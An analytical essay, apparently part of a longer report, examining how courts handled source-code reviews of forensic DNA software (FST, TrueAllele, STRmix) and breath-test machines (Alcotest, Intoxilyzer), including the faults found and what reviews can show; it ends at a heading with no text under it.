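New York City's medical examiner started using FST in April 2011 and, for more than five years, refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a protective order. In 2016 the federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence. Nathan Adams, the systems engineer who later supported the request in *Pickett*, examined it and found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which could remove part of the DNA evidence before FST calculated a likelihood ratio.

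Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, reconstructed how it got there. Adams and two defence lawyers are among the co-authors. The laboratory took FST offline almost as soon as it had begun using it, and brought it back in June 2011 with the function added. The population frequencies of the alleles at one locus should never total more than 100%. In FST they sometimes did, perhaps because the laboratory gave very rare alleles a minimum frequency, or because stray alleles had got into the sample. The new function avoided the problem in three steps:

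1. It listed every allele that appeared at a locus in any test of the sample.
2. It added up the frequencies of those alleles in each of four reference populations.
3. If the total reached 97% in any one of the four, it deleted the locus from the evidence and from everyone's profile.

FST then continued the calculation without the locus, and its report did not show the omission. The program multiplies the ratios from different loci, so dropping a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1.

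Whether deleting a locus helps or harms a suspect depends on the suspect's alleles. Suppose a three-person mixture has five alleles at one locus, A to E, which make up 30%, 25%, 20%, 17% and 6% of the population's alleles, and that no alleles are missing and no stray ones appear. The five total 98%, so FST deletes the locus. If the suspect has two copies of A, the other two people must supply exactly one copy each of B, C, D and E. The likelihood ratio is 24/(360 × 0.30 × 0.98), or about 0.23, where 24 and 360 are the numbers of ways to distribute the alleles among two and three unknown people. This is evidence against the suspect having contributed, so deleting the locus harms the suspect by making the final ratio more than four times higher. If the suspect instead has A and the rare E, the ratio at the locus is about 2.5, so deleting it helps the suspect.

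*An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern with a near copy of FST's model. Deleting a locus usually lowered the ratio for people with rare alleles and often raised it for people with common ones. Co-author John Buckleton helped develop STRmix, which replaced FST in New York.

### How far the step moved results

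The news organisation ProPublica and a legal clinic at Yale asked the judge in *Johnson* to lift the protective order. The judge unsealed the experts' findings and the code, and ProPublica published the code in 2017, which allowed anyone to measure what the function did.

Matthews and colleagues ran two copies of FST, one with the function and one without, on the 439 mixtures the laboratory prepared for its own validation study. The function deleted at least one locus in 104 of them, or 23.7%. The verbal label the laboratory would have reported ("limited", "moderate", "strong" or "very strong" support) changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people whose DNA was in the mixtures. Three true contributors went from inclusion to exclusion, and one went from exclusion to inclusion.

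The researchers also compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it, a total of 28,000 comparisons. In five of these, FST implicated the non-contributor only when the function was on. Matthews and colleagues concluded that the function skewed results towards false inclusion.

Their own tables support a weaker conclusion and don't show that FST was systematically biased against defendants. Labels for non-contributors moved towards exclusion 73 times and towards inclusion 43 times. FST falsely included 23 non-contributors whether the function was on or off, although the function changed which people they were. The unchanged total doesn't lessen the harm to anyone whom FST wrongly included because of the deletion. The researchers saw the skew when they plotted the ratios for all four populations, whereas the laboratory reported only the lowest of the four.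 Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the laboratory had intended to harm the defence.

Eugene Lien, the laboratory's assistant director, replied in a June 2017 affidavit that the change had not affected FST's methodology and that the laboratory therefore did not have to submit it to the state commission that had approved the program. A program that ignores a locus in almost a quarter of mixtures is using a different method from one that counts every locus, although the modest effect on results gives Lien's claim some support. The laboratory's experts had testified about the version that counted every locus. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* adds that the laboratory also didn't mention the change in its peer-reviewed validation article, which it submitted after making the change.

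*Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory tested the new version on twelve samples, comparing ratios from before and after the change. The function deleted a locus in only two of them. In 2013 the laboratory added four more samples, none of which triggered the function. Someone who saw only the test results could not have known how little they covered. Code review and testing worked much better together than either had alone. Matthews and colleagues learned from the code which experiment to run, and the laboratory's 439 mixtures then showed the size of the effect.

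By then, FST had been used in about 1,350 criminal investigations. Criminal Legal News reports that the *Pickett* judges later drew on the faults found in FST when they considered another program, TrueAllele.

The court ruling most damaging to FST came in January 2022, when New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed Daniel Rochat's conviction for a 2012 murder and ordered a new trial. Investigators had swabbed the kitchen sink of a flat that Rochat had access to. FST calculated that one DNA mixture from the sink was 71.2 million times more probable if it came from the victim and an unknown person than if it came from two unknown people. In *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (Geiger, 2022), the court held that scientists had not generally accepted either FST or the laboratory's "low copy number" testing, which produces profiles from very small amounts of DNA.

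*Rochat* is weaker evidence against FST's accuracy than it may seem. The program had not linked Rochat to the sink. It calculated that the DNA mixture was 575 times more probable if it came from the victim and an unknown person than if it came from the victim and Rochat. The court also rejected both the software and the laboratory technique, so the outcome doesn't show how much the code review contributed.

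### TrueAllele on two computers

*Ellis*, in which the court ordered the disclosure of TrueAllele's code, concerned a handgun that police found in a car. TrueAllele had given a ratio of 21.4 trillion for Lafon Ellis, in a sample that Cybergenetics thought contained DNA from four people. At first, the defence's experts would have had to read the code on a read-only iPad and take notes with pen and paper. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reported in 2021 that the defence teams in *Ellis* and *Pickett* had objected and won an electronic copy that they could run.

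Adams and Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, had explained to the court why an iPad was inadequate. They cited research that puts effective reading speed at about 200 lines an hour, twenty times Perlin's figure. At that rate, one person could read TrueAllele's 170,000 lines in 850 hours, or about five months of full-time work. But they wanted to run the program in a debugger rather than read every line. A debugger pauses a program after each instruction and shows what it has calculated so far. They could then follow Ellis's data through the code and see which parts it used. This required every component of the program and instructions for assembling them.

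The protective order seemed to grant this. It covered the code for the version used in the case, all the outside software that the code relied on, engineering documents, and records of bugs and false inclusions. *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022) reports that the experts received two computers. One had a copy of TrueAllele that they could run but not look inside. The other had the source code, but some files and much of the supporting software were missing, and someone had taken the files out of their folders and put them all in one place. The second computer ran an operating system on which the company did not normally build TrueAllele, and it came without instructions. The experts never managed to build a working program from the code, and they could not confirm that the copy on the first computer came from it.

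Prosecutors replied that the defence could test individual functions, and that letting it build the whole program would put Cybergenetics' property at too much risk. A complete build would be worth more to a thief than a collection of files, but Matthews points out that the prosecution never explained why building the program on a controlled computer was riskier than reading the code on one. One of the prosecution's experts agreed that nobody could tell from these materials which functions had processed Ellis's data.

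No finding about TrueAllele's code became public. Ellis pleaded guilty, the protective order stayed in force, and Matthews's account describes the obstacles without saying whether the experts found any fault. Outsiders can't tell whether the experts looked and found nothing, never got far enough to find anything, or found faults they weren't allowed to disclose. When one of the *Ellis* reviewers testified in *Anderson* and named no specific fault, the judges counted that against the defence, although any of the three explanations could account for his not naming one.

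### Three days with STRmix

The STRmix reviews in the Caneiro case are the best documented, because the reviewers answered questions about them in open court. Paul Caneiro faced trial on charges of murdering four people, two of them children, in a house in Colts Neck, New Jersey, in 2018. Bode Technology analysed some samples with STRmix version 2.5.11, and the state police analysed others with version 2.8.0. In late 2024 Lemieux heard twelve days of testimony and argument on whether the results were reliable enough to put before a jury.

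Adams examined version 2.5.11 from 1 to 3 November 2022. He had expected to watch the code run, but on the first day he found that he couldn't build a working copy and asked for more documents. They arrived that afternoon, but he still lacked a licence file, so he never ran the code and could not confirm that it was the code Bode had used. His report, dated eight months later, dealt mainly with how the developers had documented and tested their work.

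Paul Martin, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a consultant, reviewed versions 2.5.11 and 2.8.0. When he had trouble with 2.8.0, he asked the developers for help and got it. He read the code without running it, examining some parts closely and "surfing across" the rest. He was assessing its general quality, not hunting for bugs, and he called it "quite good" and professionally written. His main technical worry was that version 2.5.11, unlike 2.8.0, had no safeguard against numbers too large for the space the computer sets aside for them. He did not show that this had ever produced a wrong result.

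Caneiro's lawyers conceded that their experts had found no bugs in either version. Lemieux said that Adams had stopped at the first obstacle and then let eight months pass without asking for help or telling the court, and he gave Adams's opinions minimal weight. He gave significant weight to Martin but called Martin's conclusions mostly "superficial impressions". A third expert, Mats Heimdahl, had read STRmix's documentation but not its code, and had called the program "not ready for prime time". The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025) accused Heimdahl of misusing a newspaper article to suggest that code review had exposed catastrophic errors in STRmix. Lemieux agreed that Heimdahl had relied on inaccurate accounts of other cases.

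Some of this criticism is fair. An expert who calls a proper review essential should press hard for one, and eight months is a long time to go without mentioning a missing licence file. But Lemieux's account of Adams is not entirely consistent. He wrote that the record clearly showed Adams had not asked for assistance, although he also noted that Adams had requested and received documents on the first day, and that the two sides disputed what else Adams had asked the developers' lawyer for.

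Lerer (2025), in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, the defence's closing submission, argued that whoever caused the limits, neither expert had followed the samples in this case through the code. Lerer also noted that checking a program can take up to half the cost of developing it, far more than a public defender can spend on one client. Adams refused to review version 2.8.0, though he would have been paid for it. He had reviewed STRmix several times under tight restrictions, and supporters of the program kept citing the number of reviews as evidence that it was sound. He said he would feel "complicit" if he added another.

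The hearing's most concrete discovery came from running the finished program. Defence lawyer Christopher Godin reanalysed one sample on a laptop while Danielle Reed, the Bode analyst who had handled it, confirmed each step. Reed had ruled out one person by eye, but STRmix gave a ratio of 9,730 in favour of that person having contributed. After a break, Reed explained that she had excluded the person at a locus where STRmix uses a placeholder for an allele that may have dropped out, and that Bode had since stopped making such exclusions. Nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading the source code, because it came from an analyst's decision.

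### Which standard applies

The defence found no bug, so it relied more heavily on the argument that nobody should trust STRmix until independent engineers had checked it against an accepted standard. It proposed IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The standard sorts software into four levels by how much harm a failure could do. At level 4, where a failure could kill people, the people who check the program can't be the people who wrote it. They must also answer to different managers, and an outside organisation must control their budget.

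Engineers call software "safety-critical" if its failure could cause serious harm, as with aircraft controls or radiation machines. All three of the defence's software experts put STRmix in this category, since a wrong result could help send someone to prison for life. The institute agreed, writing in comments on a draft of NIST's review of DNA mixtures that DNA software should count as reliable only after independent verification and validation. Lerer quotes Buckleton as accepting that STRmix belonged at level 4, but Lemieux understood him to say only that he was willing to work to the standard for a safety-critical system.

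The defence's best argument for checking the process was that some errors produce plausible results. Suppose STRmix gives a true contributor a ratio of 10,000 when its equations, correctly applied, would give 50,000. A laboratory that tests STRmix on known samples will see that it included the right person and record a success. To catch the error, someone has to check the calculation against a specification, and STRmix had no requirements document until Adams complained that it lacked one. Martin found no tests of individual components in version 2.5.11 and too few in version 2.8.0. Buckleton himself said the documentation "needs a step up".

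Heimdahl also argued that everyone involved in building an autopilot has an incentive to find its faults, because airlines, pilots and passengers all suffer when a plane crashes. Police and prosecutors buy DNA software, but defendants are harmed by its errors.

Lemieux rejected the comparison with aircraft. An autopilot failure may cause harm before anyone can step in, but a STRmix result goes through an expert witness, cross-examination and a jury, and may be discounted at any stage. He found no regulator that treated STRmix as safety-critical, and Martin had acknowledged that IEEE 1012 was voluntary. Lemieux also thought that what mattered was whether STRmix worked, and he saw no point in asking whether the developers had written their documents in the proper order. They had built it to solve a problem in their own laboratories, so they already knew what it had to do.

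For that question he relied mainly on standards from forensic science, above all ANSI/ASB Standard 018, an American standard for validating probabilistic genotyping programs. It requires the developer to test the program, and each laboratory to test it again on known samples like those in its casework. Both laboratories in the case were accredited to it. The standard sets no minimum score and leaves each laboratory's technical leader to decide whether the results are good enough. The defence thought this defeated the purpose, but Lemieux considered it normal scientific practice.

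Standard 018 does include a limited check on the arithmetic, which it calls an accuracy study. The tester compares the program's ratio with one worked out by hand or by other software. This is possible for one person's DNA and for some two-person mixtures, but not for the larger mixtures for which laboratories most need STRmix. Adams weakened the defence's case on this point by suggesting in his report that accuracy studies should also cover samples whose true contributors nobody knows, which the standard calls unsuitable.

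A program can pass the tests under Standard 018 and still contain coding errors that a check under IEEE 1012 might find, so Lemieux went too far when he wrote that verification "has nothing to do with the reliable functionality of a program". Cross-examination before a jury also can't protect a defendant who pleads guilty, as Anderson and Ellis did.

The defence also overstated its case. It called independent verification and validation the only way to show that software is reliable, but IEEE 1012 states that software can meet the standard and still fail. Adams accepted that STRmix came closer to meeting the standard than any similar program, but insisted that there was no "partial credit". Under that rule, a judge would have to treat the best-documented and worst-documented DNA programs as equally unproven.

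An outside firm could still carry out the check. Lerer said such firms were easy to find and named Harbor Experts, which employs Martin and so would stand to gain. The firm would not have to repeat the program's whole history, because engineers can write a detailed specification for existing code and test the code against it. Lemieux decided only that admissibility didn't require the check, not that the check would be worthless.

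### What a review that finds nothing can show

Lemieux correctly wrote that passing a code review shows only that the reviewer found no proof of unreliability. He also wrote that failing to find errors has, at best, "no bearing on their existence", but this is true only if the search had no chance of finding any.

How much a judge learns from a review that finds no faults depends on how likely the review was to find one. Suppose the judge thinks a program is equally likely to contain a serious fault or not. If a review with an 80% chance of finding such a fault finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 50% to about 17% under Bayes' rule. If the review had only a 5% chance of finding it, the probability falls to about 49%.

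Nobody has measured these chances for STRmix, but the Caneiro reviews were probably much nearer the second case. Adams could not run the code, and Martin skimmed it without looking for bugs. Heimdahl told the court that reviewers mostly find errors by luck. Martin's reading is reasonable evidence that competent programmers wrote STRmix, but they could still have made mistakes. The defence argued that the results should be excluded because bugs probably remained. Lemieux was entitled to reject that argument, since the experts had not connected any bug to Caneiro's samples. But he also described Martin's review as a form of peer review, and a skim like Martin's is a weak form of it.

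FST's undisclosed function was also easier to find than most coding errors. It had a descriptive name and a comment explaining what it did, so a reader who knew the published method could see that the code differed from it. A reviewer would probably need to run the program to find an arithmetic error that affects only certain four-person mixtures. Reading code is therefore a better check on whether a developer has described a program honestly than on whether every calculation is right.

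### What protective orders do to shared knowledge

A protective order can keep outsiders from learning much from even a thorough review. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a serious fault, but only a 20% chance of being free to report it. Outsiders then have a 10% chance of hearing about the fault, so the reviewer's silence should reassure them very little.

Adams was in roughly this position. He had examined STRmix's code in earlier cases, and implied at the Caneiro hearing that he had seen serious flaws. He said confidentiality agreements and court orders prevented him from describing them. He also would not say whether he expected the code to have changed since. Lerer added that the New Zealand laboratory behind STRmix had threatened lawsuits. Lemieux accepted that Adams was bound by these restrictions, but noted that they hadn't stopped him from hinting at flaws. He found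 Adams less credible because Adams could not reproduce the flaws.

A judge can't give much weight to flaws that a witness won't identify, because otherwise witnesses could discredit any program by hinting at flaws. But the secrecy also helped the developers. Their supporters could say that experts had reviewed STRmix four or five times without finding a critical flaw. The person who had done most of those reviews could not say in public what he had found or how little he had been able to check. Several reviews by one person under similar restrictions are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent reviews.

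Secrecy also makes each defendant pay for the same work again. Adams couldn't help Caneiro with what he had learned about STRmix in other cases. A judge could reduce the problem by letting reviewers report suspected faults under seal to the developer and other courts, without publishing the code.

After the judge in *Johnson* unsealed FST's code, researchers on both sides of the argument could study the function. Matthews and colleagues measured how often it deleted evidence, and Gasston and colleagues worked out when the deletion helped a suspect. Publication also protected the city laboratory from exaggerated claims, because the published tables show that the function did not change the number of false inclusions.

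Matthews and colleagues want access to the software settled before it produces a result against a defendant, who would otherwise have to ask for access afterwards. They recommend that laboratories spending public money favour programs with open code, published bug records and detailed test results, and that contracts stop forbidding outsiders to test the software or publish what they find. Companies may charge more for software on those terms or decline to sell it, but a laboratory can bargain over access before it buys.

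## What source-code reviews of breath-test machines found

Breath-test machines are much easier to review than TrueAllele or STRmix, so if reading code works well anywhere in forensic science, it should work on them. Their arithmetic is short, the same readings always give the same result, and technicians can check a machine at any time with a solution of known alcohol content. Experts have read the code of machines in New Jersey, Minnesota and Washington state.

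Lawyers in these disputes often treated three different problems as one. Code can be hard to follow or break good programming practice, although nobody has traced a wrong result to it. It can contain a fault that changes the result. It can also depart from its specification and still measure alcohol accurately.

### New Jersey: two firms and a programmer

Twenty drivers in Middlesex County challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-test machine made by the German company Dräger, which New Jersey had chosen to replace its ageing Breathalyzers. Dräger refused to disclose the source code, so a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, heard four months of evidence without it and found the machine generally reliable. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court saw considerable force in the argument that a machine that keeps measuring known samples correctly needs no further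 explanation. But the drivers' constitutional rights were at stake, and the court ordered a review of the code after Dräger joined the case in 2007.

In its 2007 *State v. Chun* order, the New Jersey Supreme Court gave an independent firm 90 days to report. The two sides couldn't agree on a firm, so each chose and paid for its own. King then heard ten more days of testimony, including some from Brian Shaffer, the Dräger employee responsible for the code.

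According to *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*, the drivers' firm, Base One, recommended that New Jersey suspend use of the Alcotest until someone had checked its software against an accepted programming standard. Base One also thought that little in the code was unique to Dräger. The drivers' expert told King that the code contained thousands of errors, was written in an outdated style, relied on global variables (stored values that any part of a program can change), and followed no recognisable design standard. Dräger and the state said that most of these criticisms concerned style. Hoens agreed and declined to impose a programming standard.

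The drivers also challenged the way the machine averages its infrared readings, which it takes every quarter of a second. It averages the first two, then averages that result with the third reading, and so on. Three readings a, b and c give ((a + b)/2 + c)/2, which equals a/4 + b/4 + c/2, so the last reading counts as much as the other two together. Readings of 0.070, 0.080 and 0.090 give 0.0825, whereas an ordinary average gives 0.080. The effect is stronger in a real test because the machine requires a breath of at least 4.5 seconds, or eighteen readings, and the last four of eighteen carry about 94% of the weight.

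The drivers were right that this is not an ordinary average. But the last readings measure air from deep in the lungs, which best reflects the alcohol in the blood, and Hoens concluded that the weighting made the result more accurate. The machine also waits for the reading to level off, so the readings that count most are nearly equal.

Neither firm noticed a second calculation when it read the code. The calculation became known only because Shaffer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. Dräger had described the Alcotest's two measurements of each breath, by infrared light and by fuel cell, as completely independent, but the software sometimes used one to adjust the other. An ageing fuel cell reacts more slowly, and the machine stops measuring before the reaction has finished, so an old cell reads low. When a test on the known solution showed this drift, the software raised the fuel-cell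 reading of the driver's breath by up to a quarter of the gap between the two measurements.

The adjustment is small, but it can matter near the legal limit of 0.08. Suppose both of a driver's breaths give 0.084 by infrared and 0.079 by fuel cell. New Jersey uses the lowest reading and drops the third decimal, so without the adjustment the result is 0.07. The adjustment adds a quarter of the gap between the two readings, which raises 0.079 to just over 0.080 and puts the driver over the limit. The higher figure may well be more accurate, since an old fuel cell reads low. But the adjustment also makes the two measurements agree more closely, and several witnesses had relied on the measurements' independence as a reason to trust the machine.

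Bruce Geller, Dräger's own expert, found the only fault that the court thought could produce a wrong result. If the readings from the first two breaths differ too much, the driver gives a third breath, which brings the total to six readings. The program had set aside space for only four. Storing the extra readings caused a buffer overflow, which corrupted the second fuel-cell reading. Shaffer admitted that he had introduced the error.

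Suppose the first breath gives 0.105 by infrared and 0.104 by fuel cell, the second 0.082 and 0.079, and the third 0.083 and 0.081. The first breath is too far from the others to count. The lowest remaining reading is 0.079, so the result should be 0.07. The faulty program skips the 0.079, takes the next lowest reading, 0.081, and reports 0.08.

### Why the court admitted the Alcotest

Hoens ordered Dräger's software corrected but did not throw out the existing three-breath tests, because the machine's printout shows all six readings accurately and only the final figure can be wrong. The state had to recalculate each affected result on a worksheet the court attached to its order and give the calculation to the trial judge.

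Dräger had also switched off a check that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. Most of the experts expected a machine without the check to freeze, and the drivers' expert could not explain how it would print a wrong number instead. The court ordered the check to be switched back on. It also required recalibration every six months, a version number on every printout, detailed public notice of software changes, and training for defence lawyers at a reasonable price. Only Dräger would be able to change the software.

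The latest version of the software had doubled the permitted disagreement between readings. King had recommended a narrower range before the drivers' experts saw any code, so this important correction did not depend on the review. Hoens restored limits of 0.005 or 5% either side of the mean, whichever is wider. Readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084 have a mean of 0.086, so the lowest acceptable reading is 0.081. Because the 0.080 reading is below that, the state cannot use the test to prove that the driver was over the limit. The wider range had also hidden the buffer overflow, because fewer drivers had to give a third breath.

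Hoens trusted the machine despite these findings mainly because it measured known solutions correctly and because its fuel-cell readings were sometimes higher than the infrared ones, so the software wasn't simply raising every fuel-cell reading to match the infrared one. These are good reasons, but the court was less convincing when it wrote that the record "leaves us confident that its errors have been revealed". Two firms had just failed to find a calculation that altered one of the machine's two measurements. Checks with a known solution would not have exposed the buffer overflow either, because it affects only tests with three breaths.

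The dispute over the changes took years to settle. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that lawyers for 20 drivers accused the state of failing to revise the software as ordered. The court rejected their challenge and again found the machine reliable.

### Minnesota: the showing needed to see the code

In 2006 Dale Underdahl asked for the source code of Minnesota's breath machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, in a dispute over his driving licence. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court refused to block an order in his favour. Criminal cases raised the separate question of how much a defendant must show to get the code. Judge Crippen of the state's Court of Appeals recorded prosecutors' objection that defendants had not shown that the code was relevant or that the state controlled it.

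Meyer wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Underdahl* (2009), which covered Underdahl and another driver, Timothy Brunner. Trial judges had given the state 30 days to produce the code or face the dismissal of some charges. The Supreme Court required defendants to offer some evidence that the code might bear on guilt or innocence. Underdahl lost because he had offered only argument. Brunner won after filing nine exhibits, including a computer scientist's testimony about voting-machine code and the defence report on New Jersey's Alcotest. He had to explain why a review might find a fault in the Intoxilyzer, but he did not have to identify one.

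Many drivers could meet that test by filing similar papers. *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (Anderson, 2012), the Minnesota Supreme Court's later ruling, counted more than 4,200 cases in which judges had granted access. In 2010 the court sent the challenges to a single trial judge, Jerome Abrams, who heard the experts over two weeks that December.

The most damaging finding for the drivers came from Computer Forensic Services, the company they had hired to analyse the code. It concluded that the machine gave valid measurements and worked as designed. Karl Schubert, who had gone through the code line by line for the company, then testified for the drivers, while the company's vice president testified for the state.

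Another defence expert, Timothy Black, spent six and a half hours with the code in Kentucky and ran his own experiments. He found that the machine did little to check its own condition. Its radio interference detector responded to frequencies around 150 megahertz, but mobile phones used around 900 megahertz. Abrams accepted that a phone could affect a reading if it was very close, but he criticised Black for failing to document his tests. The state's expert said police could keep phones away from the machine.

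Schubert's strongest criticism concerned the machine's margin of error more than programming mistakes. He thought a result of 0.08 had a margin of about 10%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.072 to 0.088, yet the machine printed no margin. Minnesota had asked the manufacturer for accuracy within about 3%. Abrams replied that the two figures measured different things, because human breath varies more than a laboratory solution does, and that printing a margin was a question of policy. His reading of the evidence is fair, but a driver with a result of 0.081 would still want to know the margin, which has to be measured by testing people and can't be found by reading code.

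### The output that Minnesota stopped trusting

The hearing did confirm a fault that changed what the machine reported. A driver normally had to blow at least 1.1 litres of air, but in one version of the software, blowing very hard raised the requirement to about 1.8 litres. A driver who blew hard and stopped at 1.5 litres would have given enough breath, but the machine would report a "deficient sample". Minnesota law treats failure to give two adequate samples as a refusal, so the driver could face a charge without the machine producing an alcohol figure.

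This fault could also be found without reading the code. Staff at the state's forensic laboratory had been writing to the manufacturer, CMI, about the acceptance rules since 2006. Their own tests showed that the problem arose only when someone blew "exorbitantly hard".

Abrams therefore found the machine's numerical results reliable but not its reports of a deficient sample, and the Supreme Court agreed. Those reports could be relied on only if other evidence, such as an officer's observation that the driver had not blown unusually hard, ruled out the software as the cause. Denning (2013) wrote in *Breath Tests* that the state had mostly won the six-year dispute.

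The court also barred drivers from repeating the rejected code arguments at their own trials. Drivers could still question how an officer had run the test, and Abrams was willing to consider a substantially new analysis of the code. Three justices dissented, including Meyer, who had written the ruling on access. Justice Alan Page argued that the code could still matter in an individual case, for example if a phone had been close to the machine. Justice Anderson answered that experts could tell a jury how phones affect the machine, but not that the code fails to detect them. Holding one thorough hearing instead of thousands makes sense, but this limit on testimony seems hard to justify. If an officer left a phone beside the machine, the jury would have good reason to ask whether the machine would have detected it.

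### Washington: a report without a machine

Washington's police chose a newer Dräger machine, the Alcotest 9510. According to DUI Central, the dispute over the machine's code began with a driver who contested a result in 2015. Defence lawyer Jason Lantz hired two engineers, Falcon Momot and Robert Walker, to review the code under a protective order that let them report their findings within limits. They received the code and a file of Washington's settings, but no machine.

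Slashdot's *Researchers Say a Breathalyzer Has Flaws, Casting Doubt On Countless Convictions* reports that the engineers found flaws that could produce incorrect results. Dräger sent the engineers a cease-and-desist letter about distributing its source code, but Techdirt's *Researchers Find Breathalyzers To Be Just More Faulty Cop Tech* objected that nobody had distributed any. In *Bad breathalyzer code means countless DUI convictions are unsafe* (2018), Dräger's spokesperson, Marion Varec, stressed that the code was highly proprietary and that the protective order limited its use.

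That headline was much stronger than the engineers' own claims. The engineers called their report preliminary and had not confirmed any of the flaws on a working machine. Some of the flaws may have been faults that change results, and others may have been only untidy code. A few days of experiments on an Alcotest with Washington's settings could have shown which ones affected results.

### Washington: rounding and truncating

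In 2021 the Washington State Patrol disclosed a different problem with the Alcotest 9510. The machine takes two breaths and measures each of them twice. If any of the four readings is more than 10% from their mean, one breath probably contained alcohol from the mouth, and the test does not count. The state toxicologist, Fiona Couper, had issued a regulation in 2010 that set out the calculation:

1. Calculate the mean of the four readings and round it to four decimal places.
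2. Multiply the mean by 0.9 and by 1.1, and cut both answers off at three decimal places.
3. Accept the test if all four readings lie within those limits.

The machine cut the mean off at four decimal places instead of rounding it, which can decide whether a test counts. If the readings are 0.082 and 0.086 for the first breath and 0.100 and 0.101 for the second, their mean is 0.09225. The machine cuts this to 0.0922, which gives a lower limit of 0.082, and accepts the test. Under the regulation, the mean becomes 0.0923, the lower limit is 0.083, and the test fails.

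Such cases are very rare. The State Patrol reviewed 81,000 tests and found none that the machine had accepted but should have rejected under the regulation. Prosecutors also argued, according to HeraldNet, that truncating the mean could benefit drivers. That is only partly true, because rounding can raise either limit. The machine's method therefore sometimes rejects a high reading that the regulation allows and sometimes accepts a low one that it forbids.

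The case that reached the courts did not depend on the difference. Austin Keller had driven into a ditch in 2020, and his readings were 0.117, 0.116, 0.117 and 0.116. Their mean is exactly 0.1165, so it needed no rounding.

But Couper had sworn in 2015 that every approved machine followed the regulation. In Kitsap County District Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Regarding Defense Motion to Suppress* (2022), four judges found that this was untrue, that Couper had known about the mismatch for over a decade, and that the state had used false or misleading declarations in tens of thousands of cases. They excluded Keller's result and all other Alcotest printouts in their court. They reasoned that the legislature had left the choice of method to the toxicologist, so judges could not substitute another method just because it seemed harmless.

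In *State of Washington v. Austin River Keller*, Gordon McCloud (2024) reversed that ruling for the state's Supreme Court. The court agreed that the machine had never followed the regulation and that Couper's declaration was false. But the regulation required that the mean "will be calculated and rounded" without specifying who had to do it or when, so an expert could redo the calculation correctly at trial. This protects drivers in the rare cases where the machine wrongly accepts a test, but only if someone does the calculation.

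By then the Washington State Patrol had changed the regulation to match the machine. Its *WSR 22-21-032* (2022) describes the change as correcting "an administrative oversight". If the Kitsap judges were right about how long Couper had known, that description is too favorable to the agency.

Dräger had built what the state ordered. The 2008 purchasing specification, which Couper also approved, required the mean to be cut off at four decimal places. The program met that specification but not the regulation, and checking it against either document would not have shown how accurately the machine measured alcohol. Anyone who compared the two documents could have found the mismatch without reading any code.

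### How much weight each finding deserves

Untidy code should be tested more thoroughly, especially in unusual conditions, but untidiness is a poor reason to discard results that good tests support. The judges in New Jersey were right to ask for evidence linking the untidy code to a wrong result. However, they separated untidiness from faults too sharply, because programming standards exist partly to prevent mistakes like storing six readings in a space for four.

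Reviewers who find a fault that changes results need to describe when it takes effect. The New Jersey fault occurred when a person gave a third breath, and the Minnesota fault when a person blew very hard, so courts could identify the affected tests without rejecting all the others. New Jersey could even correct its results, because each printout included the individual readings and the remaining arithmetic fit on a worksheet, but nobody could correct a TrueAllele likelihood ratio this way.

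When a program departs from its specification, someone must decide which of the two to change. If officials have sworn that the two agree, the departure also raises a question about honesty. The Kitsap judges were right to treat false declarations as serious, but excluding every result was a blunt response to a difference that had affected none of the 81,000 accepted tests. New York's FST was a harder case because its undisclosed step did change results.

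Even a good review covers only the version the reviewers read. *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2010), from Seton Hall's law school, notes that New Jersey's contract with Dräger barred the state from reverse engineering the Alcotest, or taking it apart to work out how it operates. Dräger's *Alcotest 9510 Washington Technical Manual* (2014) contains a similar ban on recovering the source code. Dräger has since discontinued the Alcotest 7110, and in *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* the state asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to consider the 9510 as its replacement.

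## Tests on samples whose answer is known

Judges who refused to order disclosure of DNA software relied mostly on validation studies, which test a program on samples with known contributors. Studies of TrueAllele and STRmix have found few false inclusions, and almost none with a large likelihood ratio. But experts have testified to likelihood ratios in the trillions and error rates of one in trillions, far beyond what these tests could measure directly.

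### How laboratories build the tests

The DNA usually comes from volunteers, often laboratory staff. For *Compound and Conditioned Likelihood Ratio Behavior within a Probabilistic Genotyping Context*, researchers took cheek cells from unrelated volunteers, measured how much DNA each sample yielded and mixed chosen amounts. They then made a series of dilutions from each mixture. They picked some donors because their alleles overlapped. One set of three donors had no more than four alleles between them at any locus, so their mixture could look as if it came from two people.

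A good study varies the number of contributors, each one's share and the total amount of DNA. Equal shares are hard to separate, and very unequal ones can hide the minor contributor.

The program then calculates a ratio for each true contributor and for many non-contributors. A computer usually simulates the non-contributors by drawing their alleles at random according to how common each allele is. A ratio above 1 for a non-contributor is a false inclusion, and a ratio below 1 for a contributor is a false exclusion.

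*DNA Mixture Interpretation*, the NIST review (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), points out that such a test can show that a ratio is on the right side of 1 but not what the ratio should have been. Testers can partly get round this by checking many ratios together, which statisticians call calibration. Suppose a test makes equal numbers of comparisons with contributors and non-contributors. Among the ratios close to 1,000, there should be about 1,000 contributors for every non-contributor. If there are only 100, the program is overstating the evidence, which testers would miss if they only counted how many ratios were on the right side of 1.

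### What the main studies found

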